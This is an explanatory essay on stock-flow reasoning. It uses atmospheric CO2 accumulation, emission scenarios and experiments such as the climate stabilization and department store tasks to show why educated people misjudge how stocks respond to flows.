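# Wait-and-see reasoning about accumulating stocks, from climate policy to dependence on AI

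## Stocks, flows and delays

Wait-and-see is the policy of putting off costly action until harm is evident, on the assumption that people can then correct it. Many people favour it for climate change, perhaps partly because they misunderstand how quantities build up. Carbon dioxide (CO2) in the atmosphere rises for as long as emissions exceed removal, but many educated people expect it to level off soon after emissions stop growing. Handing work to artificial intelligence raises a similar question about whether human skill and organisational experience can decline while everything still seems to run well.

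The past decade is a fair example of the carbon puzzle. Total emissions grew by only 0.3% a year over 2016–25, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before, according to *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), a release from the Global Carbon Project, the international group of scientists that draws up the world's carbon accounts. The rise in atmospheric CO2 did not slow to match. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O’Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 2.6 parts per million (ppm) a year over 2015–24.

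A bathtub is enough to explain this. The water in the tub is a stock: a quantity that exists at a moment and changes only through its flows. The tap supplies the inflow and the drain carries the outflow, and both are rates, so many litres a minute. Mass balance is the rule that connects them. The water rises when inflow exceeds outflow, falls when outflow exceeds inflow, and stays level only when the two are equal. In symbols, with S for the stock:

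dS/dt = inflow − outflow

Here dS/dt is the rate at which the stock changes. The rule doesn't depend on whether the inflow is growing. If a tap runs at a constant rate and the drain removes water half as fast, the water rises to the rim. The number of trained nurses in a hospital follows the same rule, with newly qualified staff as the inflow and departures as the outflow.

Public debt is also a stock, and each year's deficit adds to it. Suppose a government owes 1,000 billion and runs a deficit of 100 billion, so that after a year it owes 1,100 billion. If it halves the deficit to 50 billion the next year, the debt still rises, to 1,150 billion. The debt falls only if the government runs a surplus.

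The correlation heuristic is the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its inflow. It is wrong in both examples, but it works very well when the inflow grows exponentially at a steady rate, which may be why people trust it. If the inflow grows by a constant percentage g each year and nothing flows out, the stock eventually equals the yearly inflow divided by g. At 2% growth, the stock is then always fifty times the yearly inflow, both double every 35 years, and their curves have the same shape. If a fixed share k of the stock drains away each year, only the ratio of stock to inflow changes, to 1/(g + k). No other kind of growth keeps this ratio constant, because a stock can stay a fixed multiple of its inflow only if the inflow grows in proportion to its size.

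When the inflow stops growing, the stock and the inflow no longer follow the same pattern. If the inflow levels off and the stock has no outflow, the stock keeps rising in a straight line, as fast as it was rising just before the change. Someone who had watched only the growth years would have had decades of evidence for the mistaken rule that the two always move together.

### The carbon arithmetic

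In round numbers, people emit 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, the oceans and land plants take up 20 billion, and the other 20 billion stay in the air. About 7.8 billion tonnes of CO2 make one part per million (ppm), so the concentration rises by 20 ÷ 7.8, or about 2.6 ppm, a year. Climate modellers usually count only the carbon, and *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* (Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent figure of 2.124 billion tonnes of carbon per ppm.

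If emissions stay at 40 and uptake stays at 20, the concentration of CO2 in the air rises by 64 ppm in 25 years. If emissions fall by a quarter, to 30, the concentration still rises by 1.3 ppm a year. Emissions have to halve to stop the rise, and fall further before the concentration starts to drop.

*Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) gives measured figures for 2025, converted here from carbon to CO2. People emitted 42.8 billion tonnes. The oceans took up about 11.7 billion tonnes and the land about 13.2 billion, while 16.1 billion stayed in the atmosphere and raised the concentration by 2.06 ppm. These three amounts total just under 2 billion tonnes less than emissions because scientists estimate each item separately. For 2026, the Global Carbon Project expects fossil fuel emissions to fall by 0.4%, partly because the Iran conflict has cut oil use. It expects peat fires and forest damage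 in south-east Asia to more than offset that fall, bringing total emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes. The projected CO2 concentration rises by another 2.2 ppm to 427.7 ppm, 54% above its 1750 level.

Year-to-year changes in the CO2 concentration can be a misleading guide to emissions. The concentration rose by a record 3.73 ppm in 2024 and by little more than half as much in 2025, though emissions were almost identical. Most of the difference came from the outflow. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had weakened the uptake of carbon on land, which then recovered in 2025 to its highest level on record. The exact split is doubtful because the 2024 accounts failed to balance by about 6 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) warns that the current El Niño will probably weaken the land's uptake again in 2027. The concentration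 could then rise faster in a year when emissions fall.

The drain in this tub can speed up or slow down. Higher CO2 drives more carbon into seawater and plants, so uptake responds much more to the amount already in the air than to what people emit in a given year. Warming works against this. Friedlingstein (2026), who leads the carbon accounts, gives an average uptake over 2016–25 of 11.1 billion tonnes a year for the ocean and 9.2 for the land, together about half of emissions. Land uptake was 19% lower, and ocean uptake 8% lower, than they would have been without climate change and natural variability. The land's uptake has been roughly flat since 2000 and the ocean's since 2016. A constant uptake of 20 billion tonnes a year therefore describes the last decade fairly well, but it may not hold for the next. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025) attributes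 only about 8% of the rise in CO2 since 1960 to the weakening of the drain.

If emissions stayed constant, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would keep rising on any timescale that matters to policy, because part of each tonne stays in the air more or less permanently. In an ordinary leaky tub with the tap running steadily, the water would eventually level off, because more drains out as the level rises. In the simple carbon model that Sanderson and colleagues use, the part of each tonne that stays in the air is typically 15 to 30%. At 40 billion tonnes a year, it would add 0.8 to 1.5 ppm annually, even after the oceans and plants had absorbed all they could of the rest.

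### Four emission cases

Much of the confusion about what happens "after emissions stop" comes from treating four different situations as one. One of the four is net zero, in which people remove as much CO2 as they emit.

| Case | Emissions | CO2 in the air | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions stop growing | Reach a peak, then hold or fall | Rises until emissions drop to the level of uptake | Rises |
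| Emissions are constant | Stay at today's level | Rises year after year | Rises by about 0.2°C a decade |
| Concentration is constant | Drop at once to the level of uptake, then keep shrinking | Flat | Creeps up for centuries |
| Net emissions are zero | Zero, after removals | Falls | Roughly flat |

When emissions peak, the inflow is at its largest, so CO2 is rising about as fast as it ever will, leaving aside swings in uptake. Emissions may then plateau, decline or grow again. Glen Peters, one of the scientists behind the carbon accounts, cautions in the Global Carbon Project release that a one-year drop is not evidence of a peak unless structural change drives it.

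Constant emissions cause steady warming because temperature rises almost linearly with the total CO2 that people have ever emitted. Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate that every 180 billion tonnes adds about 0.1°C, so 43 billion tonnes a year adds about 0.24°C a decade. In *flat10MIP*, Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025) ran a set of climate models with constant emissions of 10 billion tonnes of carbon (about 37 billion tonnes of CO2) a year. After a century, the models had warmed by between 1.1 and 2.4°C. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) puts actual human-induced warming at 0.27°C a decade, somewhat faster than the CO2 calculation implies, with other greenhouse gases and the loss of cooling from air pollution contributing.

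Holding the concentration of CO2 constant would require cutting emissions, not just holding them constant. Emissions would have to fall by about half immediately, then further as the oceans and plants adjusted to the fixed concentration. Hausfather (2021), in *Will global warming ‘stop’ as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?*, puts the compatible emissions at around 30% of the current amount, shrinking over time. The surface would still warm, because the deep ocean takes centuries to catch up with the air above it. Model runs from 2007 gave about 0.5°C of further warming over a hundred years.

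After emissions reach net zero, the oceans and plants keep absorbing CO2 from past emissions, so the amount in the atmosphere falls. This cools the surface, while the ocean's unfinished warming heats it. Sanderson and colleagues fitted a simple model to ten large ones and found that, fifty years after emissions cease, the ocean effect is +0.22°C and the CO2 effect is −0.23°C. They call the match a physical coincidence, and individual models differ by as much as 0.6°C. Borowiak, King and colleagues (2025), in *Revised estimates of temperature changes under net zero CO2 emissions*, filtered out natural variability and found a median change of −0.19°C, with a range from −0.44 to +0.04°C. It is reasonable to expect warming from CO2 to more or less stop, with slight cooling a bit more likely than slight warming.

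It matters in practice whether someone means constant concentration or net zero. Recent research suggests that the ocean may be holding back more warming than scientists had thought. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that if the share of warming that has already shown up were 10% lower, the planet would have another 0.5°C of warming to come at constant concentration, but only 0.05°C more fifty years after net zero.

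All of this concerns CO2 alone. Methane mostly breaks down in the air within a decade or two, so ending all greenhouse gas emissions would bring some cooling. Nathaniel Tarshish and co-authors estimate at least 0.6°C over several centuries, according to the Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026). Air pollution reflects sunlight, so ending it along with CO2 emissions would leave the world about 0.4°C warmer than ending CO2 emissions alone, according to figures Hausfather gives. Sea level would keep rising for centuries in every case.

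### What the revised science does to the argument about delay

Researchers who criticised wait-and-see in the 2000s relied heavily on physical delay. They argued that warming would continue for decades after emissions fell, so by the time harm was visible, much more would already be unavoidable. This was how most people understood the climate science of the day. Until about then, most climate models took CO2 concentration as an input and had no carbon cycle, so modellers could hold concentration constant but could not set emissions to zero. Matthews (2023), in *How much additional global warming should we expect from past CO2 emissions?*, recounts how people inside and outside science then mistook the half-degree of warming in the constant-concentration runs for the warming that would follow if emissions stopped. The IPCC's *What Would Happen to Future Climate if We Stopped Emissions Today?*,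 an explainer from the United Nations panel on climate science, plots the cases together on one chart to keep them distinct.

The objection to waiting still holds after this correction, but for different reasons. Much of the delay now comes from what people have already built. According to Matthews, existing power stations, vehicles and factories will emit enough to bring warming to or past the strictest targets of the Paris climate agreement unless their owners retire them early. If the world started today to cut emissions in a straight line from 43 billion tonnes a year to zero over thirty years, it would still emit about 650 billion tonnes, which at 0.1°C per 180 billion would add a further 0.36°C. Ten years of constant emissions before starting would add another 0.24°C, and that extra warming would stay because the temperature holds roughly steady for a long time after net zero.

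### When waiting is safe

John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney, who have run experiments on how people reason about atmospheric CO2, consider waiting safe when delays are short, feedback is clear, chances to correct are frequent, and mistakes do little harm. Their example is a kettle. One can leave it on the flame until it whistles, because the whistle comes as soon as the water boils, someone can take it off the heat seconds later, and at worst some steam is wasted.

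Atmospheric CO2 does badly on each. A decision takes decades to lower emissions by much. Feedback is hard to interpret, as the swing between 2024 and 2025 showed. Errors are hard to correct afterwards because there is no large additional way to remove CO2. Planting forests removes about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, but deforestation more than offsets it. All the newer removal methods together took out 0.002 billion tonnes in 2025, which Friedlingstein equates to less than thirty minutes of fossil emissions. According to the IPCC explainer, 15 to 40% of a very large release of CO2 is still in the air after a thousand years. The kettle is therefore a poor guide, though this doesn't prove that acting at once is right, since waiting can also bring useful information.

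Stock-flow failure, misjudging how a stock will move despite knowing its flows, is easy to confuse with forgetting a delay. Hot water takes a while to reach a shower head, and an impatient person turns the tap too far. In a pure delay like this, the output is a copy of the input that arrives later. Someone who pictured the atmosphere that way might expect CO2 to level off twenty years after emissions did, but it would still be rising in year twenty-one. Accumulation involves no such wait, because a tonne of CO2 emitted today adds immediately to what is already in the air. Real systems often contain both accumulation and delay. For example, the ocean's surface warms late because the deep water beneath it is itself a stock of heat that fills slowly.

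Misjudging exponential growth is another, separate mistake. Something that grows by 7% a year nearly quadruples in twenty years, but a person who extends the first year's increase in a straight line will guess that it grows to 2.4 times its size. That error arises only with compound growth, whereas people make stock-flow errors even when the flows are constant and the only arithmetic is 40 minus 20. Someone could get every compound-interest problem right and still expect the bath to stop filling once the inflow stops increasing.

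## The experiments on carbon dioxide in the atmosphere

Researchers can test whether people really expect this of the atmosphere with a pencil and graph paper. *Cloudy skies* (2002), by Sterman and Booth Sweeney, was an early attempt. Sterman runs the system dynamics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Booth Sweeney was then a doctoral student in education at Harvard. They had already found that well-educated students often failed to sketch the water level in a bathtub correctly from a graph of the flows through its tap and drain. They suspected that the same weakness made people comfortable with delaying climate policy.

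### The 2002 prototype

The first of their two exercises asked students to imagine that all human CO2 emissions stopped overnight in 2000. Most saw graphs of emissions, CO2 and temperature since 1950 and sketched how CO2 and temperature would continue to 2050. The others saw no CO2 graph and drew only temperature. The correct CO2 curve peaks immediately and then falls slowly. Of 97 MIT students, 22% drew something like it, as did 36% of 44 business students at the University of Chicago. The most common mistake was to draw CO2 staying level after emissions stopped, as 31% did at MIT.

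A flat line may reflect a mistake about the carbon cycle rather than a bathtub error. Someone who has forgotten that nature takes up carbon will reason that with no inflow and no outflow, nothing changes, which is correct mass balance. Sterman and Booth Sweeney themselves think this explanation is more likely.

The temperature drawings no longer work well as evidence. The researchers counted a drawing as correct if temperature rose for some time and then slowly fell, which 36% of the MIT students and 21% of the Chicago students drew. By today's understanding of net zero, the 18% at MIT who drew a level temperature were about right, but they got no credit for it. Roughly three-quarters of the students in both places drew CO2 and temperature curves that matched in shape, and that result is stronger evidence.

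The later experiments all derive from the second exercise, the climate stabilization task, in which people see a path for atmospheric CO2 and must give the emissions that would produce it. On the first day of a course in spring 2002, about 170 MIT students read a page condensed from the IPCC's non-technical summary, which included the fact that natural removal was about half of human emissions. CO2 was then at about 370 ppm. Half the students saw a graph in which it rose gradually to 400 ppm and leveled off by 2100, and the other half saw it fall to 340 ppm and level off. They then chose one of seven descriptions of the emissions needed to produce that path.

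| Emissions would have to | 400 ppm path | 340 ppm path |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rising through 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Rise about 8%, then level off | 21% | 0% |
| Rise less than 8%, then level off | 20% | 2% |
| Stay at current rates | 14% | 7% |
| Fall gradually by about 8%, then level off | 7% | 23% |
| Fall gradually by more than 8%, then level off | 18% (correct) | 22% |
| Drop at once by more than 8%, then level off | 14% | 44% (correct) |

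The marking was generous about the size of the cut, since a student who had in mind a cut of 10% got full credit although emissions had to fall by about half. It was strict about timing, and gave no credit to the 14% on the 400 ppm path who chose an immediate drop, although they had seen that emissions must fall substantially. Counting them as correct would raise the score from 18% to 32%, but 61% would still have been wrong because they thought emissions could hold steady or grow.

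The exercise could not show that anyone had violated mass balance, because it included no question about removal. A student who ticked "rise about 8%" might have assumed that forests, oceans or some new machine would be taking up more than twice as much CO2 by 2100. That forecast would be odd, but its arithmetic would be sound. To show that people contradict themselves, a researcher needs each person's estimates of both emissions and removal.

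The same students also chose a path for temperature. On the 400 ppm path, 69% correctly had it continue to rise. On the 340 ppm path only 23% did, while 76% had it fall, some of them after a few more years of warming. The students again seem to have matched one curve to another, which suggests that many in the 400 ppm group were right by luck. But the answer marked correct for 340 ppm depends on a difference of only about 0.2°C. If doubling CO2 eventually warms the world by 3°C, a common central estimate, then 340 ppm eventually brings about 0.8°C of warming over pre-industrial times, and the world had already warmed by about 0.6°C. Because it was not unreasonable to expect temperature to end up near its present level, the CO2 answers deserve much more weight than the temperature ones.

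### The 2007 study

Five years later the same two researchers published a version of the experiment that dealt with the missing outflow. Their subjects were 212 MIT students, mostly graduate students. Three-fifths had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most of the rest had trained in economics. Over 30% held a graduate degree.

Each student first read a description of the climate taken from the IPCC's summary for policymakers, which is written for non-specialists. The description covered how CO2 builds up in the air, gave emissions as roughly double removal, and included graphs of the historical record. The student then saw one of the two paths, to 400 or 340 ppm, and answered in one of three formats: drawing both emissions and removal, drawing emissions alone, or choosing from a written list as in 2002. Students also answered a question about temperature and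 had space to explain their reasoning.

In round figures for the year 2000, emissions were 8 billion tonnes of carbon a year and removal was 4 billion. At 2.1 billion tonnes per ppm, the 400 ppm path, which starts at 370 ppm, adds 64 billion tonnes to the air over the century. If emissions stay at 8 billion tonnes a year and removal at 4 billion, the air gains 4 billion tonnes a year and reaches 400 ppm in sixteen years, 84 years early. The real atmosphere also took about sixteen years to reach 400 ppm.

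In a correct drawing, removal might stay flat at 4 while emissions start falling immediately, reach the same level, and stay there until 2100. The fall would take about 32 years in a straight line, but can take longer if emissions drop quickly at first and then more slowly. In a typical wrong drawing, removal also stays flat at 4, but emissions rise to 9 or 10 and then level off, like the CO2 curve on the page above. The gap between the lines is then wider in 2100 than at the start, so CO2 is rising faster than ever when it should be stable.

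On the 340 ppm path, CO2 starts falling straight away, so emissions must drop below 4 at once and then climb back towards the removal line as the fall in CO2 slows. Someone relying on the correlation heuristic will correctly draw a decline, but one that is far too small: 8% or so, to about 7.4, which is still nearly twice removal.

The researchers used two paths to test why students did poorly. If students knew little about carbon or were confused by graphs, they should do about equally poorly on both. If they were copying the shape of the CO2 curve, they should do much worse at 400 ppm, where copying gives rising emissions but the correct answer is falling emissions, than at 340 ppm, where both give falling emissions. The 2002 scores were 18% at 400 ppm and 44% at 340 ppm, which is what we would expect if students were copying the curve.

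In 2007, 58% of those on the 400 ppm path thought emissions could stay level or rise, close to the 61% in the prototype. The new evidence came from the students who drew both emissions and removal, 84% of whom violated mass balance. In 63% of cases, emissions exceeded removal even though CO2 was supposed to be stable. The mean gap between the two lines was 2.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year, enough to raise atmospheric CO2 by 1.3 ppm a year.

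Ignorance of the carbon cycle can't explain the errors in these drawings, because the researchers compared each student's emissions with the removal that the same student drew. A student who expected machines to remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air could pass by drawing removal rising to meet emissions.

The 84%, the 63% and the 2.8 billion tonnes all come from just one of the three formats, though later accounts often give the impression that they describe all 212 students. Sterman's 2008 summary for a wide scientific readership gives the figure of 212, describes everyone as estimating removal first, and then reports the 84%. *Knowing how and knowing when* (Sterner, Adawi and colleagues, 2019) also gives the 84% as a share of the 212. But students who drew only emissions, or ticked a box, could not reveal a contradiction, like those of 2002. The finding therefore rests on fewer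 students than these accounts suggest. There is no particular reason to think those students were a weak group, since the written-list format gave results equivalent to the drawings.

The written explanations support the same conclusion, though less decisively. The researchers found correlational reasoning in 35% of them and some mention of mass balance in 25%. To count as mentioning mass balance, an explanation only had to show awareness that emissions and removal both affect the stock, and a person can know that and still reason incorrectly. For example, one student in 2002 noted that net removal would stay about the same while CO2 rose, and concluded that emissions would rise until 2100 and then stabilise.

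The error occurs even without the historical graphs. Those graphs show emissions and CO2 rising together for a century or more, and hurried readers may simply extend both trends. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up without the graphs on 68 mid-career managers, and 96% violated mass balance. The managers were different people from the students, so the result doesn't show that removing the graphs made matters worse.

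### Repeats outside MIT

In the 2002 work, students had about ten minutes for the first exercise and were not paid or graded. Sterman and Booth Sweeney conceded that more time or better incentives might improve the results and left the question to future research.

Moxnes and Saysel (2004), in *Misperceptions of Global Climate Change*, took up that challenge. They put 251 students in Istanbul and Bergen in charge of a simulated world and paid them according to how well they hit a target. The students had ample time, calculators, a complete description of the model, and no other countries to bargain with. The model is a leaky bathtub:

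dC/dt = E − 0.013 × C

C is the carbon in the air above its pre-industrial amount, in billions of tonnes, and E is emissions per year. Natural processes remove 1.3% of C annually. The simulation starts in 2000 with C at 150 and E at 8, so removal is only about 2. Students had to bring C to 300 by 2040 and keep it there until 2100. At 300, removal is 300 × 0.013 = 3.9, so emissions have to fall to 3.9 to hold C steady. Students entered emissions for the whole century, decade by decade, before seeing any result. They could raise emissions by at most 25% a decade or cut them by at most 15%.

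Only 59 of the 251 faced the task in this plain form, and the others worked on altered versions. On average the 59 missed the target by more than 150 billion tonnes, over half of the target itself, and their answers were overwhelmingly too high. Under the model's equation, a student who left emissions at 8 for the entire century would have missed by about 123 billion tonnes, so the average participant, who had money at stake, did worse than someone who changed nothing. A few extreme answers may have raised that average. The mathematics and science students in Bergen overshot by only about 50 billion tonnes, while the worst group overshot by around 230.

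Those results make it hard to blame the errors on vague instructions or lack of effort, but they don't show that the students were incapable of the calculation. When Moxnes and Saysel presented the same problem as pumping air into a leaky balloon, people overshot much less. But when a questionnaire afterwards asked directly for the removal rate at the target (3.9), which the solution depends on, only 24 to 44% of each group could work it out.

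Other researchers have stayed closer to the original experiment. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, collected earlier studies and found that between 6 and 44% of participants answered the climate stabilization task correctly. The top figure somewhat overstates people's understanding, because it was the 2002 score on the 340 ppm path, where the correlation heuristic at least gives an answer in the right direction.

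Xie and colleagues then ran the task themselves in 2016, on 141 staff and students at the University of Western Australia. In the original task, CO2 settled at 400 ppm by 2100. The air had already reached that level by then, so they used a rise to 420 ppm, a figure that is now out of date too. Participants chose among four graphs, each with the same absorption line and a different emissions line, and had no time limit. At the first attempt, 44% chose correctly, this time for a rising CO2 path. Another 26% chose emissions that rise and then level off, 9% chose emissions that level off immediately, and the remaining 21% chose emissions that fall, but not far enough to equal absorption.

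Almost two-thirds of this group understood that emissions had to come down, a much better result than at MIT in 2002. Their written reasons were also more varied than the early papers suggested. Correlational reasoning appeared in 21% of them, and 28% applied mass balance incorrectly, for instance by claiming that CO2 holds steady as long as the difference between emissions and absorption does. Xie and colleagues warn that their format may have reduced use of the correlation heuristic, since people who must draw their own lines have nothing to compare.

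The format is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Sterner and colleagues used a very similar one and got a much lower score. Their 214 participants, from 49 countries, were taking a free online course on sustainability and had just watched an introductory video on climate change. They saw emissions of 36 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and uptake of 18, and chose among graphs showing both flows. Only 21% were right. About 45% chose the graph that matched the shape of the CO2 curve, making it the most popular answer. Yet when the researchers asked in words how emissions and uptake must relate for CO2 to stabilise, 54% got it right, and 70% answered correctly when the question was about a bathtub. The score on the climate stabilization task therefore measures whether people apply the rule unprompted, and it understates how many know it.

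Repeats of the climate task seem to have become rare since 2020, though research on accumulation continues, often with other problems. Choudhary, Rao and Dutt (2023), in *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?*, tested 90 science and engineering students at a technology institute in India. They used the "department store" problem, in which people see a graph of how many shoppers enter and leave each minute and must work out when the store is fullest and emptiest. The half of the students who had taken a five-month course in system dynamics did better than the rest. The experiment is useful here mainly because it took place outside the West. Choudhary and colleagues point out that most earlier studies used Western universities, especially American ones, and that Chinese students with strong mathematical training have made fewer errors. A figure from MIT may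 therefore not apply even to students elsewhere.

### From students to the public

Nearly all the participants were students or people attending something they had signed up for. The usual argument for taking their results seriously is that they should find the task easier than most people would. If people with science degrees at MIT draw a tub whose inflow always exceeds its outflow but whose water level stays constant, the average voter is unlikely to do better. Some evidence supports this argument. Sterner and colleagues found that better-educated participants scored higher, and in Bergen the mathematics and science students overshot less than the arts students in the plain version of the simulation. However, Xie and colleagues looked at age, sex, field of study, climate knowledge, attitudes and thinking style, and found that the few that mattered predicted who would answer correctly barely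 better than chance.

Interest in the subject doesn't seem to prevent mistakes either. Of the online participants who answered a question on policy, 93% wanted strong action on emissions immediately, yet the group scored 21%. This result is informative about committed people, but such a sample represents any country's population poorly, as Sterner and colleagues acknowledge.

The MIT results can support a guess that the error is common among the public, but they can't provide a percentage. Xie and colleagues cite one study that found low scores among the public and among people with a professional stake in a climate research project. However, scores vary so much with the task's format and path that a single number would mean little.

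Broader surveys have put a more direct question to a wider range of people. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that tests what people know about the world, asked in its *Climate Misconception Study* (2024) what would happen to the average global temperature if net CO2 emissions halved today. The choices were that it would decrease, stay the same or keep increasing. According to Gapminder's *Survey Results*, 67% got it wrong. The share who correctly chose "keeps increasing" was 34% in Britain, 33% in Germany, 29% in Sweden, 20% in Colombia and 16% in Turkey, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

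The Gapminder question tests whether people know that the oceans are still warming in response to CO2 already in the air, so its result is not the MIT result on a larger scale. A person who did the bathtub sum correctly would conclude that halving emissions stops the rise in CO2, at least at first. If that person then assumed that temperature follows CO2, they would answer "stays the same", which Gapminder counts as wrong.

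In a survey, a mistaken belief about how long CO2 stays in the atmosphere can look like stock-flow failure. Sterner and colleagues mention work by Dryden and co-authors, who asked people how long it stays there and found that they expect it to be gone within decades. If a tonne of CO2 did last only twenty years on average, the concentration would get most of the way to its ceiling within forty years after emissions stopped growing. Someone who believes this and expects CO2 to level off fairly soon is therefore reasoning correctly from a false belief. A survey question about what happens when emissions stop growing cannot distinguish this person from someone who ignores removal altogether, but a task in which people draw both emissions and removal can.

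## Why educated people misjudge accumulation, and what helps

It is hard to study why people make these mistakes by asking about carbon dioxide, because people bring beliefs about forests, technology and politics to the subject. Much of the research on stock-flow failure therefore uses the department store task, the puzzle about shoppers that Choudhary and colleagues gave their students. Sterman published it in 2002, and it requires no knowledge of science.

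### The department store task

The graph shows people entering and leaving a store over thirty minutes. Entries peak at minute 4, exits peak at minute 21, and the two lines cross once, at minute 13. Participants say when the most people entered and when the most left, either before or after they say when the store was fullest and emptiest.

People can answer the questions about entering and leaving by finding the peak of each line. The questions about how many people are in the store require mass balance but no calculation. Until minute 13 more people enter than leave, so the number inside rises. After that more leave than enter, so the number falls. The store is therefore fullest at minute 13.

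The store must be emptiest at either the start or the end, depending on whether it gained more people before minute 13 than it lost afterwards. The area between the lines represents the gain or loss, and the area after the crossing is twice the area before it. If the store started with 200 people and gained 100, it would hold 300 at minute 13, then lose 200 and finish with 100. It is emptiest at minute 30 whatever number it started with.

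Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave this task to 173 students at the start of a graduate course at MIT. All of them had taken calculus, and 71% had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Answers within a minute of the right one counted as correct. 96% correctly identified when the most people entered the store, and 95% when the most people left. Only 44% correctly identified when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

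The most common wrong answers were minute 8 for when the store was fullest (29% of students) and minute 17 for when it was emptiest (30%). At minute 8 the entering line is furthest above the leaving line, so the store is filling fastest. But more people still enter than leave in minute 9, so the store keeps getting fuller. At minute 17 the store is emptying fastest, and it continues to empty for another thirteen minutes. Another 17% of students chose "can't be determined" for the fullest moment, and 25% chose it for the emptiest.

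### Easier versions of the task

Cronin and colleagues changed the task to test three possible explanations for why people misjudge accumulation: sixty data points may be too many to handle, shops may be too unfamiliar, or students with nothing at stake may not try.

| Version | University | People | Fullest: right | Emptiest: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 30 minutes | MIT | 173 | 44% | 31% |
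| 12 minutes, line graph | MIT | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| 12 minutes, bar chart | MIT | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| 12 minutes, table of numbers | MIT | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| 12 minutes, numbers in sentences | MIT | 59 | 47% | 42% |
| Store | Carnegie Mellon | 18 | 22% | 17% |
| Water in a bathtub | Carnegie Mellon | 13 | 23% | 31% |
| Distance between two cars | Carnegie Mellon | 16 | 38% | 31% |
| No reward | George Mason | 37 | 19% | 22% |
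| Free to leave once right, first try | George Mason | 32 | 16% | 13% |
| 5 minutes, no warm-up | George Mason | 37 | 8% | 16% |
| 5 minutes, after a warm-up | George Mason | 37 | 27% | 38% |

None of the changes brought scores near the 95% that students managed on the flow questions in the original task. Cutting the data from thirty minutes to twelve raised scores a little, but chance could explain the gain. The bar chart did best, and its lead over the line graph on the "fullest" question just missed statistical significance. Cronin and colleagues conclude that the display is not to blame, though it would be safer to conclude only that it isn't the main cause.

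The test of familiar settings is weaker than it looks because the bathtub group had only 13 people. Each person accounted for almost 8 percentage points of the group's score, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit. The result shows only that a bathtub setting doesn't lead everyone to the right answer.

In the test of motivation, students could leave as soon as all four answers were right, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. On their first attempt they did no better than students with no such incentive. An experimenter then marked the wrong answers, without explanation, and asked them to try again. Of the 27 students who still had the "fullest" question wrong, only 4 got it right on the second attempt. Scores eventually levelled off at 81% and 84%, and several students never found the answers. Some of those who did may have got there by elimination, since each rejected answer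 ruled out one of the few points that stand out on the graph.

The warm-up gives the clearest evidence that some people lack the idea of accumulation altogether. The store starts empty, ten people enter and five leave each minute, and students write down how many people are inside after each of the first five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Of 37 students, 18 got this wrong, and most of those 18 wrote 5 every time. None of the 18 could say when the store was fullest on the next graph, but about half of the students who got the warm-up right could.

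Difficulty in reading graphs doesn't explain much either. In *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) recruited 957 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person saw eighteen versions of the store graph and judged which of the two areas between the lines was larger. They answered correctly about 98% of the time. Each then did the full task with one of the graphs, and only 18% identified when the store was fullest, and 13% when it was emptiest. People who were better at comparing areas did no better on the full task. Comparing areas helps only with finding the emptiest moment, but nearly everyone could also read off the peaks of the two lines, so they understood what the lines showed.

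### Copying the flows

A person who picks minute 8 may be using the correlation heuristic or may just have chosen a point that stands out. Cronin and colleagues therefore asked 282 more students in the same MIT course to graph the number of people in the store over the whole half hour. Each student saw one of eight pairs of flows, some of which were straight lines. Marks depended only on whether the graph rose, fell and curved in the right places, not on its numerical values.

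Overall, 46% of the students incorrectly drew the number of people in the store over time. Of those, 71%, or about a third of all the students, drew a line with the same shape as the inflow or the gap between the flows. Errors increased with the complexity of the flows. When both flows were constant, with more people leaving than entering, only 17% failed to draw a straight line downwards.

Some of these mistakes matter much more than others. In one version, the number leaving is constant while the number entering rises in a straight line above it. The store fills faster and faster, so the correct drawing curves upwards. More than half got this wrong, but nearly all of them drew a straight line upwards, which means they knew the store was filling and missed only the acceleration.

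The version that people found hardest closely resembles the carbon problem. The number of people leaving the store is constant, while the number entering rises in an S-shape and levels off well above it, so the store should still be filling quickly at the end. On this version, 81% of students were wrong, and 89% of the wrong drawings copied the S, showing that the store had stopped filling while more people were still entering than leaving. Most students therefore made the same mistake as in the carbon problem on a task where beliefs about forests or future technology can't explain it.

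Cronin and colleagues count a drawing as an example of the correlation heuristic if it copies either the inflow or the net flow, which is inflow minus outflow. Someone who copies the inflow has forgotten the outflow, whereas someone who copies the net flow has subtracted the outflow but mistaken the result, a rate, for the stock. In the original task, only 3.5% picked the minute when the most people entered, while 29% picked the minute when entries most exceeded exits. Most people who went wrong in this way had therefore noticed the shoppers leaving. The students who wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 made the simplest form of this mistake by giving the net flow instead of the stock.

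People who confuse the net flow with the stock reach the usual wrong answer about CO2. If the amount in the air were this year's emissions minus this year's removal, it would hold steady whenever that gap held steady, and emissions could level off at twice removal without harm. This confusion may explain much of the apparent disagreement over how common the correlation heuristic is. Xie and colleagues found misapplied mass balance more often than the correlation heuristic in their participants' written explanations. For example, one participant thought that bringing emissions down to equal absorption would reduce the concentration to zero. This participant treated the net flow as the stock. Cronin and colleagues would have attributed the same error to the correlation heuristic if it had appeared in a drawing.

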